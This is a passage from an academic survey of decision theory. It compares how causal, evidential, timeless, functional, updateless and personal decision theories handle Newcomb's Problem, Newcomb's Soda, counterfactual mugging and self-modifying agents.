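An agent can have other innocent reasons for wanting to follow a different rule. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses Skyrms's related idea that a decision rule should be self-recommending, meaning that by its own standards no other strategy would be better to adopt. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget things, to want different things later, or to break the rule. For instance, an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar would do best to go there and not drink. EDT recommends that she stay at home if she expects to give in, but this doesn't count against EDT. None of these exceptions applies to the causal agent in Newcomb's Problem,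 who remembers everything, still wants money and follows CDT exactly.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a correct decision theory should endorse its own use. They report that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that being inconsistent over time can be rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory is a weak candidate for the correct account of rational choice if it advises its followers to abandon it as soon as possible. But expected-utility maximisation also advises the AI parent to abandon it for an hour. Anyone who uses reflective inconsistency as an objection to CDT therefore has to show that Newcomb's Problem differs from the Alphabetical Box.

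### Which problems are fair?

Yudkowsky calls a problem fair if doing worse on it than other agents reflects badly on an agent's rationality. He proposes that a fair problem should be *decision-determined*, meaning that the payoffs depend on nothing about an agent except its decision. The Alphabetical Box fails this condition because a parent who takes A out of love loses her daughter, while a parent who takes A because it comes first alphabetically does not.

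Newcomb's Problem passes as long as the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. Nozick's original version does not quite pass, because a footnote specifies that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin. An agent who takes one box because of a coin toss therefore does worse than an agent who takes one box after deliberating. Yudkowsky assumes a predictor that can also forecast the coin toss.

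Past results alone can't show whether a problem is decision-determined. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who took vaccine B were ill for a month. Suppose also that everyone who took B happened to have the same genotype, and that people with the other genotype would be ill for only a day if they took it. The outcome then depends on genotype as well as the choice of vaccine, although the past results seem to depend only on the choice. Yudkowsky therefore applies the condition to the process that produces the outcomes. This process may involve chance and may depend on the agent's choice at any stage, but not on anything else about the agent.

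In Newcomb's Problem, the process uses the agent's choice twice, once when the predictor fills the box and again when the agent takes what is in it. In the Soda, chance determines which soda the agent drinks, and eating vanilla adds $1,000. Each choice then has the same prospects as an early commitment to it, no matter when the agent chooses, so one-boxing and eating vanilla come out best. This gives Yudkowsky a single reading of time-invariance on which both CDT and EDT are inconsistent.

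A causal theorist can still object to the description of the predictor. On Tuesday, the predictor cannot observe a choice that the agent will make on Wednesday, so it must examine something already true of him, such as his character or the state of his brain. The causal theorist regards this as a background fact, like a genotype, and thinks a problem that rewards people for their genotypes is unfair. Yudkowsky suggests that causal theorists would accept a problem as fair only if it is *action-determined*, meaning that the payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. No procedure does better than CDT on these problems, and a causal agent facing them never wants to commit himself or change his procedure.

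Yudkowsky defends the wider class by arguing that people often treat each other according to how they expect each other to act. His example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man whose car has broken down in the desert promises a passing driver a reward for taking him home. The man can't lie convincingly, and both of them know that he will have no reason to pay once he is safe. In Yudkowsky's version, the driver is selfish, would spend $20 on food and petrol, and will help only if he expects to receive $100. The driver leaves him in the desert because he doesn't want to lose $20, not because he has anything against causal theorists.

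Real people are harder to read, but Yudkowsky argues that even a faint blush is enough for CDT to get the expected utilities slightly wrong. He admits that the case is not strictly decision-determined, because some people blush more easily than others and some wrongly believe that they will pay. Parfit's example is good evidence that predictors need not be contrived. A causal theorist can agree and still say that, once the man is home, he gains nothing by paying. Yudkowsky concludes only that causal agents who expect such problems, and who don't value CDT for its own sake, will want a different procedure. He says he has not shown that CDT is irrational.

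### "Why ain't you rich?"

One-boxers also argue, more bluntly, that they tend to leave as millionaires and two-boxers do not. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, replied that if a good predictor richly rewards people it expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, adds that two-boxers never had any choice about the million, because it was not there when they chose. Carlsmith would take one box but thinks this reply is quite strong. Two-boxers nearly always choose between $1,000 and nothing, and take the $1,000, while one-boxers nearly always choose between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000, and take the smaller sum.

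Lewis also asked whether one-boxers have to accept that a predictor could foreseeably reward irrationality, and concluded that they do not. A predictor might announce that it will leave the million for people it expects to make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. If that choice were two-boxing, two-boxers would nearly always find the million, so EDT would recommend two-boxing. The same goes for one-boxing. (If EDT ranked the choices equally, neither would be irrational and the predictor would never pay, which would make two-boxing better.) The announcement therefore contradicts itself. An evidential theorist can consistently say that any choice with a large enough foreseeable reward is rational, and a causal theorist can consistently deny it. Lewis regretfully called this a standoff. Meacham similarly finds Gibbard and Harper's reply unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent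 with itself.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects that the predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, and so does not reward irrationality. Greene suspects that Gibbard, Harper and Lewis meant only that one-boxing, which gets the reward, happens to be irrational. If so, Greene thinks they should just accept that rational agents end up worse off.

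Joyce came close to accepting this in a 1999 book, which Yudkowsky quotes. Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, admits to a one-boxer, Irene, that she would have been better off as the type of person who refuses the $1,000. But Rachel says she is only "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Yudkowsky replies that Rachel needs to envy only Irene's choice. Irene's genes and reasons make no difference, because anyone who would take one box gets the same prospects. By contrast, a gum-chewer with the dangerous gene may envy people without it, but deciding as they do would not help her.

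#### Success that generalises

Greene does not think the millions vindicate EDT either, because the success of evidential agents does not generalise. Gibbard and Harper had already described a version in which the subject learns what is in the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Of a million subjects, 10,000 find the million, and all but 100 of these leave the $1,000. Causal and evidential agents would both take it, since their choice gives them no further evidence about the box. The predictor knows this, so they rarely find the million. (There are also cases in which evidential agents earn less than causal ones.) Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave $1,000 in plain view and concluded that something must be wrong with the argument from riches. Greene concludes that agents of both kinds are vulnerable to it.

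Greene proposes to test decision theories in thought experiments, much as pharmacologists test drugs. In Newcomb's Problem, the result depends on what the experimenter varies. If she varies the act and holds fixed everything it cannot affect, taking both boxes earns an extra $1,000. If she varies the theory that people follow and lets the predictor examine them, people whose theory recommends one box tend to get $1 million. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the act nor the theory affects the lesion, so smoking gives the better result in both experiments. According to Greene, one-boxers and two-boxers really disagree about which of these experiments is relevant.

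Greene's tests assume that people have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation. They also exclude rewards and punishments for holding a particular theory, a condition close to Yudkowsky's idea of fairness. If a demon killed everyone who follows CDT, that would not count against CDT, just as it would not count against a flu drug if somebody poisoned all the patients who took it.

A causal theorist can accept the results of both experiments and still ask why the second should settle what to do in front of the boxes. Greene answers that once we remove differences in belief, ability and luck, it would be odd if being rational made people do worse. This is a reasonable demand on a theory of rationality, but a two-boxer who thinks that rationality is about acts need not accept it, so Lewis's standoff remains. Carlsmith points out that appealing to "winning" does not help either, because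 a person in front of an empty box wins more by taking the $1,000.

### A causal agent that rewrites itself

If a causal agent could rewrite her code, CDT would give her a reason to make herself a one-boxer only for predictions that nobody has made yet. Yudkowsky suggests that such an agent would leave CDT behind for good. In his account, a causal agent who can make general resolutions resolves to make the best decision on every decision-determined problem, and by doing so "transforms herself wholly" into an agent who always does.

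Suppose the agent rewrites his code at 8:00 and will meet the boxes at 9:00. The predictor is right 90% of the time and examines him either at 8:30 or at 7:00. In the second case, let p be his probability at 8:00 that the box is full. CDT then values the possible instructions as follows:

| Instruction in the new code | Predictor examines him at 8:30 | Predictor examined him at 7:00 |
|---|---|---|
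| Take one box | $900,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $101,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

He will therefore write code that takes one box if the prediction came after 8:00 and both boxes if it came before. He includes this exception for earlier predictions even though he knows that a good predictor would have foreseen it at 7:00 and probably left the box empty. At 8:00 he holds the contents of the box fixed, so he reasons that leaving out the exception would not fill the box and would cost him $1,000.

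People who discuss this agent online call it "Son of CDT". Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment when the old agent outputs the new code as having "magical significance" for the successor. The payoffs and the predictor's accuracy are the same before and after that moment, but the successor takes one box in one case and two in the other.

The cut-off can also lead to worse outcomes for agents that deal with copies of themselves. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider two identical programs that play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A programmer who changes one program after the copying should make it defect, because the other will stay as it was. But if the programs rewrite themselves after the copying, each treats the other's code as fixed and rewrites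 itself to defect, so both get 1. If the original program had rewritten itself before the copying, it would have chosen to cooperate, and both copies would have received 2.

Timing also matters for an evidential agent. If she rewrites her code before the Soda trial, she will program herself to eat vanilla. After she has drunk the soda, she may think it influences what she writes as well as what she eats. Writing "vanilla" would then be bad news, so she would write "chocolate".

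A causal theorist might say the agent loses only because he had no chance to commit early enough. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004, about some other cases, that a bad result does not count against a theory if only agents who cannot bind themselves suffer it. Meacham points out that this defence does not help CDT if the predictor makes its forecast before the agent is born. Even if the agent has unlimited power to bind himself, nothing he does can influence the forecast, so he takes both boxes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes the same point about a predictor that examines the agent's DNA at birth. One-boxing is still the best policy when judged from before the prediction, but the agent is never able to decide that early.

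This case also shows a gap in Yudkowsky's defence of time-invariance. He argues that an agent who cares only about results has no reason to care when a decision was made, as long as the results are the same. If it would choose one act at 7:00 and another at 8:00, then at 6:00 it will see that one choice leads to better results and will want a procedure that makes that choice both times. The argument works if the prediction comes after 6:00. But a causal agent whose choice was predicted before his birth is already dynamically consistent in the ordinary sense. He plans to take both boxes as soon as he can plan anything, and then takes them. He never wishes for a different procedure, because no change he could make would affect the forecast.

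Yudkowsky's idea of fairness still counts against this agent, because anyone who would take one box has better prospects. But Greene says that if the forecast came before the agent existed, the experiment measures the success of whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality.

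## 2010 to 2026: Decision procedures that give both answers

A causal agent who rewrites his code at 8:00 will take one box if the prediction is made after that and both boxes if it was made before. Someone who follows Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) takes one box no matter when the prediction was made, and eats vanilla ice cream in Newcomb's Soda. Yudkowsky's post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) reduces the theory to the instruction to choose as if you controlled the output of the computation you are carrying out, wherever that computation runs.

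### The output of a computation

TDT uses causal diagrams, in which each node stands for something the agent may be unsure of and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* sets out a rule that these diagrams obey: once you know the direct causes of something, only its effects can give you more evidence about it.

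Yudkowsky found a case that seems to break the rule. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor in both, and someone has told you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You haven't done the multiplication, so you give each answer 50%. You already know all the physical causes of both displays, so by the rule, seeing one display should not change your probabilities for the other. You should then give a 25% chance to the calculator in Mongolia showing 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168. But you would not pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if that happens.

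The diagram is missing a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. Yudkowsky claims only that our uncertainty about this result behaves like uncertainty about a common cause, not that the result exists in a separate realm and acts on the displays.

A decision can be the result of a computation too. Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. A predictor copies Andy at 7:00, puts the copy through the experiment, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes only that box. Andy himself chooses at 8:00. In the causal diagram, one node stands for the output of Andy's reasoning, with arrows to the copy's choice and to Andy's.

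Andy decides by setting this node to each possible value, following the arrows to see what would change, and picking the value with the best expected result. Anything not downstream of the node stays the same.

### The two diagrams

For Newcomb's Problem and the Soda, the arrows are:

```
Newcomb's Problem
    reasoning → forecast → opaque box full or empty
    reasoning → boxes taken

Newcomb's Soda
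    random assignment → soda → $1,000,000 or nothing
    soda → craving → ice cream eaten
    reasoning → ice cream eaten → $1,000 or nothing
```

In the first diagram, changing the output of the agent's reasoning changes both the forecast and the act. If the predictor is fallible, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the reasoning to the forecast and attaches probabilities to it. With a 90% predictor, the output "one box" is worth $900,000 and "both boxes" $101,000.

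The second diagram follows Yudkowsky's treatment of the chewing-gum case, with the soda in place of the gene. It has no arrow from the agent's reasoning to the soda, so the chance that she drank the Chocolate Soda is 50% whichever flavor her reasoning recommends. If she eats that flavor, her expected payoff is $500,000 for chocolate and $501,000 for vanilla.

CDT and EDT give these figures for commitments made in advance. A follower of TDT gets the same figures in advance and when she acts, because neither diagram changes in between. She therefore has no reason to pay for a device that binds her.

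The method also gives an answer to Nozick's question about what separates the two kinds of case. Unlike a gene or a randomly assigned soda, a forecast depends on how the agent reasons.

TDT represents an agent as an outside observer would, and Yudkowsky argues that CDT does not. Bob, a causal theorist, watches a thousand games and learns that the opaque box is full whenever a player takes only that box. When his own turn comes, he holds the contents fixed while he considers each choice. He expects to take both boxes and find the opaque one empty, so to evaluate one-boxing he has to imagine that a predictor that has never been wrong is wrong about him. A causal theorist can answer that Bob's beliefs are consistent. Bob agrees that his choice is good evidence about what the box contains, and denies only that taking one box would fill it.

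### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the idea into functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. They present it as a close relative of CDT that differs in what the agent imagines changing:

```
CDT:   choose the a that maximises   E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )
FDT:   choose the a that maximises   E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) )
```

V is the value of the outcome and E its expected value. P stands for the agent's degrees of belief, G for its diagram, and x for what it has observed. The operator "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a node to a chosen value, ignores whatever would normally determine that value, and updates only the nodes downstream of it. Under CDT, the agent sets the node for its physical act. Under FDT, it sets the node for the output of its decision function, given P, G and x.

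With the 99% predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an FDT agent values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. They consider the objection that she should take the other $1,000 as well, since she knows that she follows FDT and that FDT recommends one box, and so is 99% sure that the box is full. But she can take the $1,000 only if her decision function recommends taking both boxes on this very input, and in that case the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the box empty.

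They also coin the term *subjunctive dependence* for the relation between two systems that compute the same function. It includes ordinary causation, as when a scribe copies down what a calculator displays, but excludes mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. FDT agents treat the link between soda and ice cream as a mere correlation too, so they ignore it.

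FDT also changes how an agent uses evidence. In the formula from *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the agent calculates probabilities given everything it knows about the rest of the universe. An FDT agent instead treats an observation as an input to its decision function and asks what that function should output for that input. This makes no difference in Newcomb's Problem or the Soda, where the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, but it does in cases such as counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks you to pay after you have lost a coin toss.

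### One-boxing without a logical node

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. The usual causal model begins with the agent's act. Spohn's model also includes what causes the act, namely the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, which he called the decision situation. His model does not need a node for the result of a computation. A good predictor also responds to the decision situation, so the agent can ask which decision situation would have the best effects. One that leads to one-boxing also leads the predictor to fill the box.

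Spohn's reasoning seems to favour vanilla in the Soda, because the subject's desires and intentions cannot influence which soda she drank, even though the soda may influence them. If it does favour vanilla, his version of CDT gives both answers using only ordinary causes.

Spohn's account has more trouble with a predictor who examines the agent's DNA at birth. All her beliefs and intentions come after that forecast, so they cannot have caused it. TDT avoids this difficulty because the result of a computation has no date. But a two-boxer may find Spohn's starting point easier to accept than TDT's, since everyone agrees that intentions cause things. The two-boxer can still object that an agent in front of the boxes is choosing an act and can no longer choose the intentions she had last week.

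Barnett defends a related view, policy-based causal decision theory. Barnett thinks CDT is right that only causal links matter to a decision, but wrong to leave out predictors and simulations, which respond to how the agent would act. Barnett concludes that the agent should evaluate policies instead of single acts. As a result, the agent sometimes refuses to take account of what she has observed, which Barnett admits is counter-intuitive.

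### What if a computation had a different output?

A computation has only one correct output. If an FDT agent's function outputs one-boxing, then supposing that it outputs two-boxing is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 does not equal 7,336. Anything follows from a contradiction, so logic can't determine what else would be true in that case. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and FDT relies on one whenever an agent considers an option it will not take.

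Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that every deliberating agent must imagine impossible things. Until an agent has finished deciding, it doesn't know which output is the impossible one, just as mathematicians could reason sensibly about exceptions to Fermat's last theorem before anyone had proved there were none. He thinks the causal agent is worse off, because it imagines two faithful copies of one computation giving different answers, which it already knows cannot happen.

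Yudkowsky and Soares show that an agent can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function. That question involves no contradiction by itself, but the predictor has studied the function the agent really uses. To get the right answer in Newcomb's Problem, the agent must therefore suppose that the predictor expected its real function to behave like the substitute, which brings the contradiction back.

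Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Pearl worked out how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the arrows FDT needs, so whoever describes a problem has to supply them. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical difficulty, since people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and taking that into account.

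It is also a philosophical one. In both diagrams above, whether an arrow runs from the agent's reasoning to the million dollars determines the answer. A causal theorist who regards the agent's character or brain state as a background fact will deny that the agent can treat its output as something to set, and the formula gives him no reason to change his mind.

Experiments will not settle which decision theory is right. Yudkowsky suggests that a follower of TDT could take both boxes once, out of curiosity. She would probably find only $1,000, as TDT predicts. The causal theorist proposes a different test, in which some force unknown to the predictor makes him take one box after the predictor has forecast two. He would then leave with nothing, as CDT predicts. Yudkowsky concedes that EDT, CDT and TDT are all unfalsifiable, because they disagree only about choices that the agent does not make.

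### When do two processes carry out the same computation?

Andy and his copy are an easy case. Real predictors would not copy anyone's mind, and they might not need to. In a story that Yudkowsky retells, the young Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. A predictor could likewise leave out anything that doesn't affect Andy's decision, such as the colour of the walls.

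It is less clear how much two processes can differ before they stop being the same computation. Yudkowsky counts Mary's reasoning about whether she should chew gum as the same computation as Norman's reasoning about whether he should, since both would say "I". For predictors that only approximate the agent, he draws an arrow with probabilities, which he admits is somewhat ad hoc. He thinks causal diagrams are probably the wrong tool for representing how one piece of mathematics bears on another.

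With the usual prizes, taking one box is better if changing the output of the agent's reasoning would change the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points, so a rough estimate of that change is often enough. Suppose a predictor judges 99 people in 100 by their church membership and predicts the hundredth with 90% accuracy by studying how that person reasons. An agent who doesn't know which group she is in can change her chance of a full box by 1% of 80 points, or 0.8 points, so she should take one box.

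By the same threshold, FDT would recommend chocolate instead of vanilla if the choice of soda depended on the subject's reasoning by even slightly more than 0.1 points. The pseudo-random algorithm that assigns the sodas is a computation, but it has no more to do with her reasoning about ice cream than the multiplication on Neptune does.

### If the soda changes how people reason

So far, the soda has affected only what the subject craves. But a follower of TDT or FDT eats whatever her reasoning recommends, so a craving that never enters her reasoning cannot affect her choice. To affect her choice, the soda must change the procedure she uses or the desires she feeds into it.

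Yudkowsky discusses a similar case, the chewing-gum problem. He imagines that people without the gene reason like evidential theorists and avoid gum, while people with the gene reason differently. The gene determines which procedure a person runs, but it cannot change what either procedure outputs. Someone who isn't sure which group she belongs to might think that avoiding gum would be good news. But if her procedure recommended avoiding it, everyone who reasons as she does would get the same recommendation. The whole population would then avoid gum, so avoiding it would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene.

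Yudkowsky and Soares analyze the smoking lesion the same way. The lesion gives people a taste for smoking, so the agent has one of two sets of preferences and cannot tell which. To apply their method to the Soda, suppose that people who drank the Chocolate Soda run procedure C and people who drank the Vanilla Soda run procedure V. An agent running C considers what would follow if C recommended vanilla. The chance that she drank the Chocolate Soda would still be 50%, and she would gain $1,000 if she had, so vanilla is better by $500 on average. The same reasoning applies to V, so both procedures recommend vanilla.

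If she can tell which procedure she is running, she also learns something about her soda. Vanilla is still worth $1,000 more, as it is for a subject who notices her craving.

This works only if C and V are both versions of FDT. The Chocolate Soda might instead turn its drinkers into evidential reasoners. A drinker who had planned to eat vanilla would then eat chocolate after the soda. She would be dynamically inconsistent, although FDT's recommendation would not have changed.

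Subjects who followed FDT would all eat vanilla, so the 90% figures must come from people who decide in some other way, as with CDT and EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to give it up, partly because of the same difficulty. Newcomb's Soda has much the same weakness, so getting it right is less impressive than its symmetry with Newcomb's Problem suggests.

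### Personal decision theory

Sjölander, whose diagrams came up in connection with the smoking lesion, proposed another theory in 2026, with a proof that it is optimal. In his definitions, CDT and EDT both use averages over a whole population. An agent who follows *personal decision theory* (PDT) considers what each act would do for her in particular:

```
PDT:   choose the a that maximises   E( U(a, ε) | ε; M )
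```

Here ε stands for everything that distinguishes this agent from others, U(a, ε) is the utility she would get if she did a, and M is her own model of the world.

Suppose 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% would be better off not smoking. If everyone follows CDT and has accurate beliefs about the average, everyone smokes, and 70% of them get the better result. If everyone follows PDT, each person does what suits her, so everyone gets the better result.

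Sjölander proves that a policy-maker who wanted the highest average utility could do no better than to have everyone follow PDT, under two assumptions:

- *Correct models*: a person who follows PDT knows exactly what utility each act would bring her.
- *No direct effect*: the theory a person follows affects her utility only through the act she chooses.

The theorem depends mostly on its first assumption, that the agent knows precisely what she would get from every option. Someone who knows this and takes the best option can hardly do better. In the Soda, she would have to know which soda she had drunk. The theorem therefore has little bearing on agents who are uncertain, and uncertainty is what makes Newcomb's Problem and the Soda hard.

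In Newcomb's Problem, PDT recommends taking both boxes, since the agent gains the extra $1,000 whatever the predictor has done. The theorem does not apply, because the predictor may respond to the agent's theory, which violates its second assumption. Sjölander finds that PDT does exactly as well as CDT here if the predictor responds in the same way to any two theories that recommend the same act. Both theories therefore do worse than EDT if the forecast depends strongly enough on the agent's theory.

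Sjölander does not discuss the Soda, but PDT would recommend vanilla there, because vanilla is worth $1,000 more to every subject, whichever soda she drank. The second assumption holds because the random assignment does not depend on her theory. PDT therefore gives the same pair of answers as the causal theorist, two boxes and vanilla. It also has the same inconsistency, since before the prediction an agent would expect to gain from committing to one box.

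One-boxing every time is not necessarily the best policy either. Sjölander shows that an agent who sometimes takes both boxes at random can do better, depending on how the predictor responds. Suppose the chance of a two-box forecast is the square of the agent's chance of taking both. An agent who takes both boxes one time in 2,000 then averages 25 cents more than one who never does. The same agent would do much worse against Nozick's predictor, who leaves the box empty for anyone who chooses at random.

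### Consistency beyond the two problems

An agent who had memorised "one box" and "vanilla" would also pass Yudkowsky's test in both problems. TDT and FDT improve on this by deriving the answers from a general rule, but the rule may still produce conflicts in other problems.

A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* proposed the following problem. You submit a program to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that follows TDT. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. The TDT programs know your program's code but not whether they are playing against it or against each other, and they consider both equally likely.

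If you submit a causal program, it will defect. A TDT program then reasons that cooperating will earn 5 against another TDT program and 0 against yours, an average of 2.5, while defecting will earn 1 in either case, because the other TDT program would defect too. It therefore cooperates, and your program gets 6. If you submit a TDT program, everyone cooperates and yours gets only 5, so TDT recommends submitting the causal program. A TDT agent that has to play in person will want to rewrite itself beforehand as an agent that defects, even though it would otherwise cooperate when the time came.

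Yudkowsky replied that the case falls outside the problems TDT was meant for, because the other programs respond to how your program's decision depends on theirs, not only to what it decides. He also wondered whether the other programs might defect against anyone who submits a causal program, to discourage people from doing so. He listed who moves first in such a contest as an unsolved problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no fair problem in which an FDT agent wants to replace its procedure, and they have not managed to construct one in which another theory does better. But they have no precise definition of fairness. They describe a game in which players lose if they act the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The payoffs depend only on what each player does, yet this agent always loses and followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare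 this agent's result with that of a causal agent in a matching game that uses a copy of him, but they don't know how to construct such games in general. Critics also object to FDT's advice in cases that may well be fair, such as Bomb, where an agent who follows it takes a box that she can see contains a bomb.

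## 2009 to 2026: Choosing the whole plan before any evidence arrives

In both of Yudkowsky's problems, the agent learns nothing about the money between planning and acting. If she does learn something, following the best plan can mean giving up money, or even her life, for the sake of a possibility she knows didn't happen. Causal and evidential agents refuse to do this, but two theories from 2009 and 2010 can require it, because they choose whole plans and judge them by what the agent believed before any evidence arrived.

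### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Omega, an honest being that can predict what people will do. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. On heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would give it $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100. Nothing else will ever depend on your answer.

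Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth (0.5 × $10,000) − (0.5 × $100) = $4,950, and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs $100. A causal agent refuses because his payment can't cause anything he wants. An evidential agent refuses too, because learning that she is the sort of person who pays would be good news only if she didn't know how the coin had landed. Before the toss, either of them would have paid up to $4,950 to be bound to the plan to pay.

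The umbrella-carrier always did what she had planned, but only because nobody rewarded her on clear mornings for what she would do on dark ones. Omega offers this kind of reward. What you get on heads depends on what your plan says to do on tails, so changing the plan for tails also changes what you get on heads. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026), which tries to map all the possible decision theories, lists an environment that responds to the whole plan as one of a few features that explain many known failures of consistency.

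In Nesov's story, you hear about the arrangement only after the coin has landed. You never planned to pay, so you can refuse and still be dynamically consistent in the ordinary sense. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 50% in the calculation comes from if the coin has already landed. Someone who pays must be following the plan that would have looked best to her if she had considered it before the toss. This is a stricter standard than the one Strotz applied to savers, which was to keep to plans they had actually made.

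In a symmetric variant, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay always gain $9,900, and people who refuse get nothing. But an evidential agent would probably pay too, because paying on heads is good evidence that she would have paid on tails. This makes the variant closer to ordinary Newcomb's Problem, so it is little help in deciding whether to pay in Nesov's original.

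### Newcomb's Problem with both boxes transparent

Evidential agents also fail in Gibbard and Harper's version of Newcomb's Problem, in which the agent sees what is in the boxes before choosing. The best plan depends on exactly what the predictor predicts. As Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, notes, it may consider what she would do on seeing the large box full, on seeing it empty, or both. Suppose that it fills the large box if it expects her to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million, and that it is right 90% of the time. She has four possible plans:

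| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes only the large box | Takes both | $900,100 |
| Takes only the large box | Takes only the large box | $900,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | $101,000 |
| Takes both | Takes only the large box | $100,100 |

Before the prediction, CDT and EDT both recommend the plan worth $900,100. But once an evidential agent can see the million, her choice is no longer evidence about it, so she takes both boxes, as a causal agent does. Beforehand, she would have paid up to $799,100 to bind herself to that plan. EDT passed Yudkowsky's test in the ordinary problem only because the agent couldn't see inside the closed box.

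This case breaks a different condition of the umbrella-carrier's proof. The plan now affects which evidence the agent will see, since her chance of seeing the million is 90% if she plans to leave the $1,000 and 10% if she doesn't. The value of a plan δ that covers both kinds of case is

```
V(δ) = Σ_z Pr(z | δ) Σ_s Pr(s | z) u(δ, z, s)
```

For the umbrella-carrier, the probability of each piece of evidence z was the same under every plan, and the utility depended only on the act the plan listed for that z. Here the probabilities depend on the plan, and in counterfactual mugging the utility after a given z depends on the whole plan.

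If the predictor instead considers what she would do on seeing an empty box, the best plan is to leave the $1,000. An agent with this plan will rarely see an empty box, but if she does, she gets nothing.

Some people's intuitions match these plans. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class were evidential theorists. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their reasons for taking one box applied equally to transparent boxes. They thought committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there.

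### Does timeless decision theory pass?

Timeless decision theory (TDT) recommends one box and vanilla, but it does not clearly recommend paying Omega. Its 2009 formula accounts for everything else the agent knows. Once the coin lands tails, she knows that no output of her reasoning can win her the $10,000, so the formula recommends keeping her $100. That choice conflicts with the plan that was best before the toss.

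The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* says that TDT's answer "seems undefined". It adds that Yudkowsky argued for paying if Omega will return, since paying improves your chance of getting the $10,000 next time. A causal agent could pay for the same reason, and the argument doesn't help in a single encounter. The formula is harder to apply to transparent boxes, because the agent has seen their contents, but those contents also depend on her reasoning. If she holds fixed what she has seen, she takes both boxes.

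Functional decision theory (FDT) removes the difficulty because it treats what she sees as an input to her decision function. Under FDT, she should pay Omega and leave the $1,000.

### Updateless decision theory

A theory under which agents pay Omega already existed in 2009, when Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed what was later called updateless decision theory (UDT). LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* introduces it as a way to deal with dynamic inconsistency, and begins with impatient people much like Strotz's savers.

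Dai describes an agent as a program, S. Its input is a record of everything it remembers and perceives, and its output is a decision. The world is a larger program that runs S. Since S doesn't know which world it is in, it has a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. When it receives an input, it considers each possible output, works out how all these worlds would run if it gave that output, and chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

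S keeps every world in its calculation, whatever it has seen. It can ignore a world that never gives it this input if nothing there depends on how it would respond to that input, because such a world contributes the same amount whatever S decides. In counterfactual mugging, S can't ignore the world where the coin landed heads, because in that world Omega predicts what S would do on tails. If S starts with $100 and would pay on tails, it ends up with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, it always has $100. Paying is better even if Omega predicts imperfectly, as long as it raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

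An updateless agent still responds to evidence. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores more points for giving a higher probability to the colour that comes up. The best plan starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 after one red ball, as ordinary updating would. The umbrella-carrier's proof holds here because S's score after one series of draws never depends on what it would have said after a different series.

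In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher Will MacAskill objected to judging choices by the agent's original probabilities. He imagines a person who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus. Avocado was the better choice by her original probabilities. Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the best plan by those same probabilities is to eat whichever she turns out to like.

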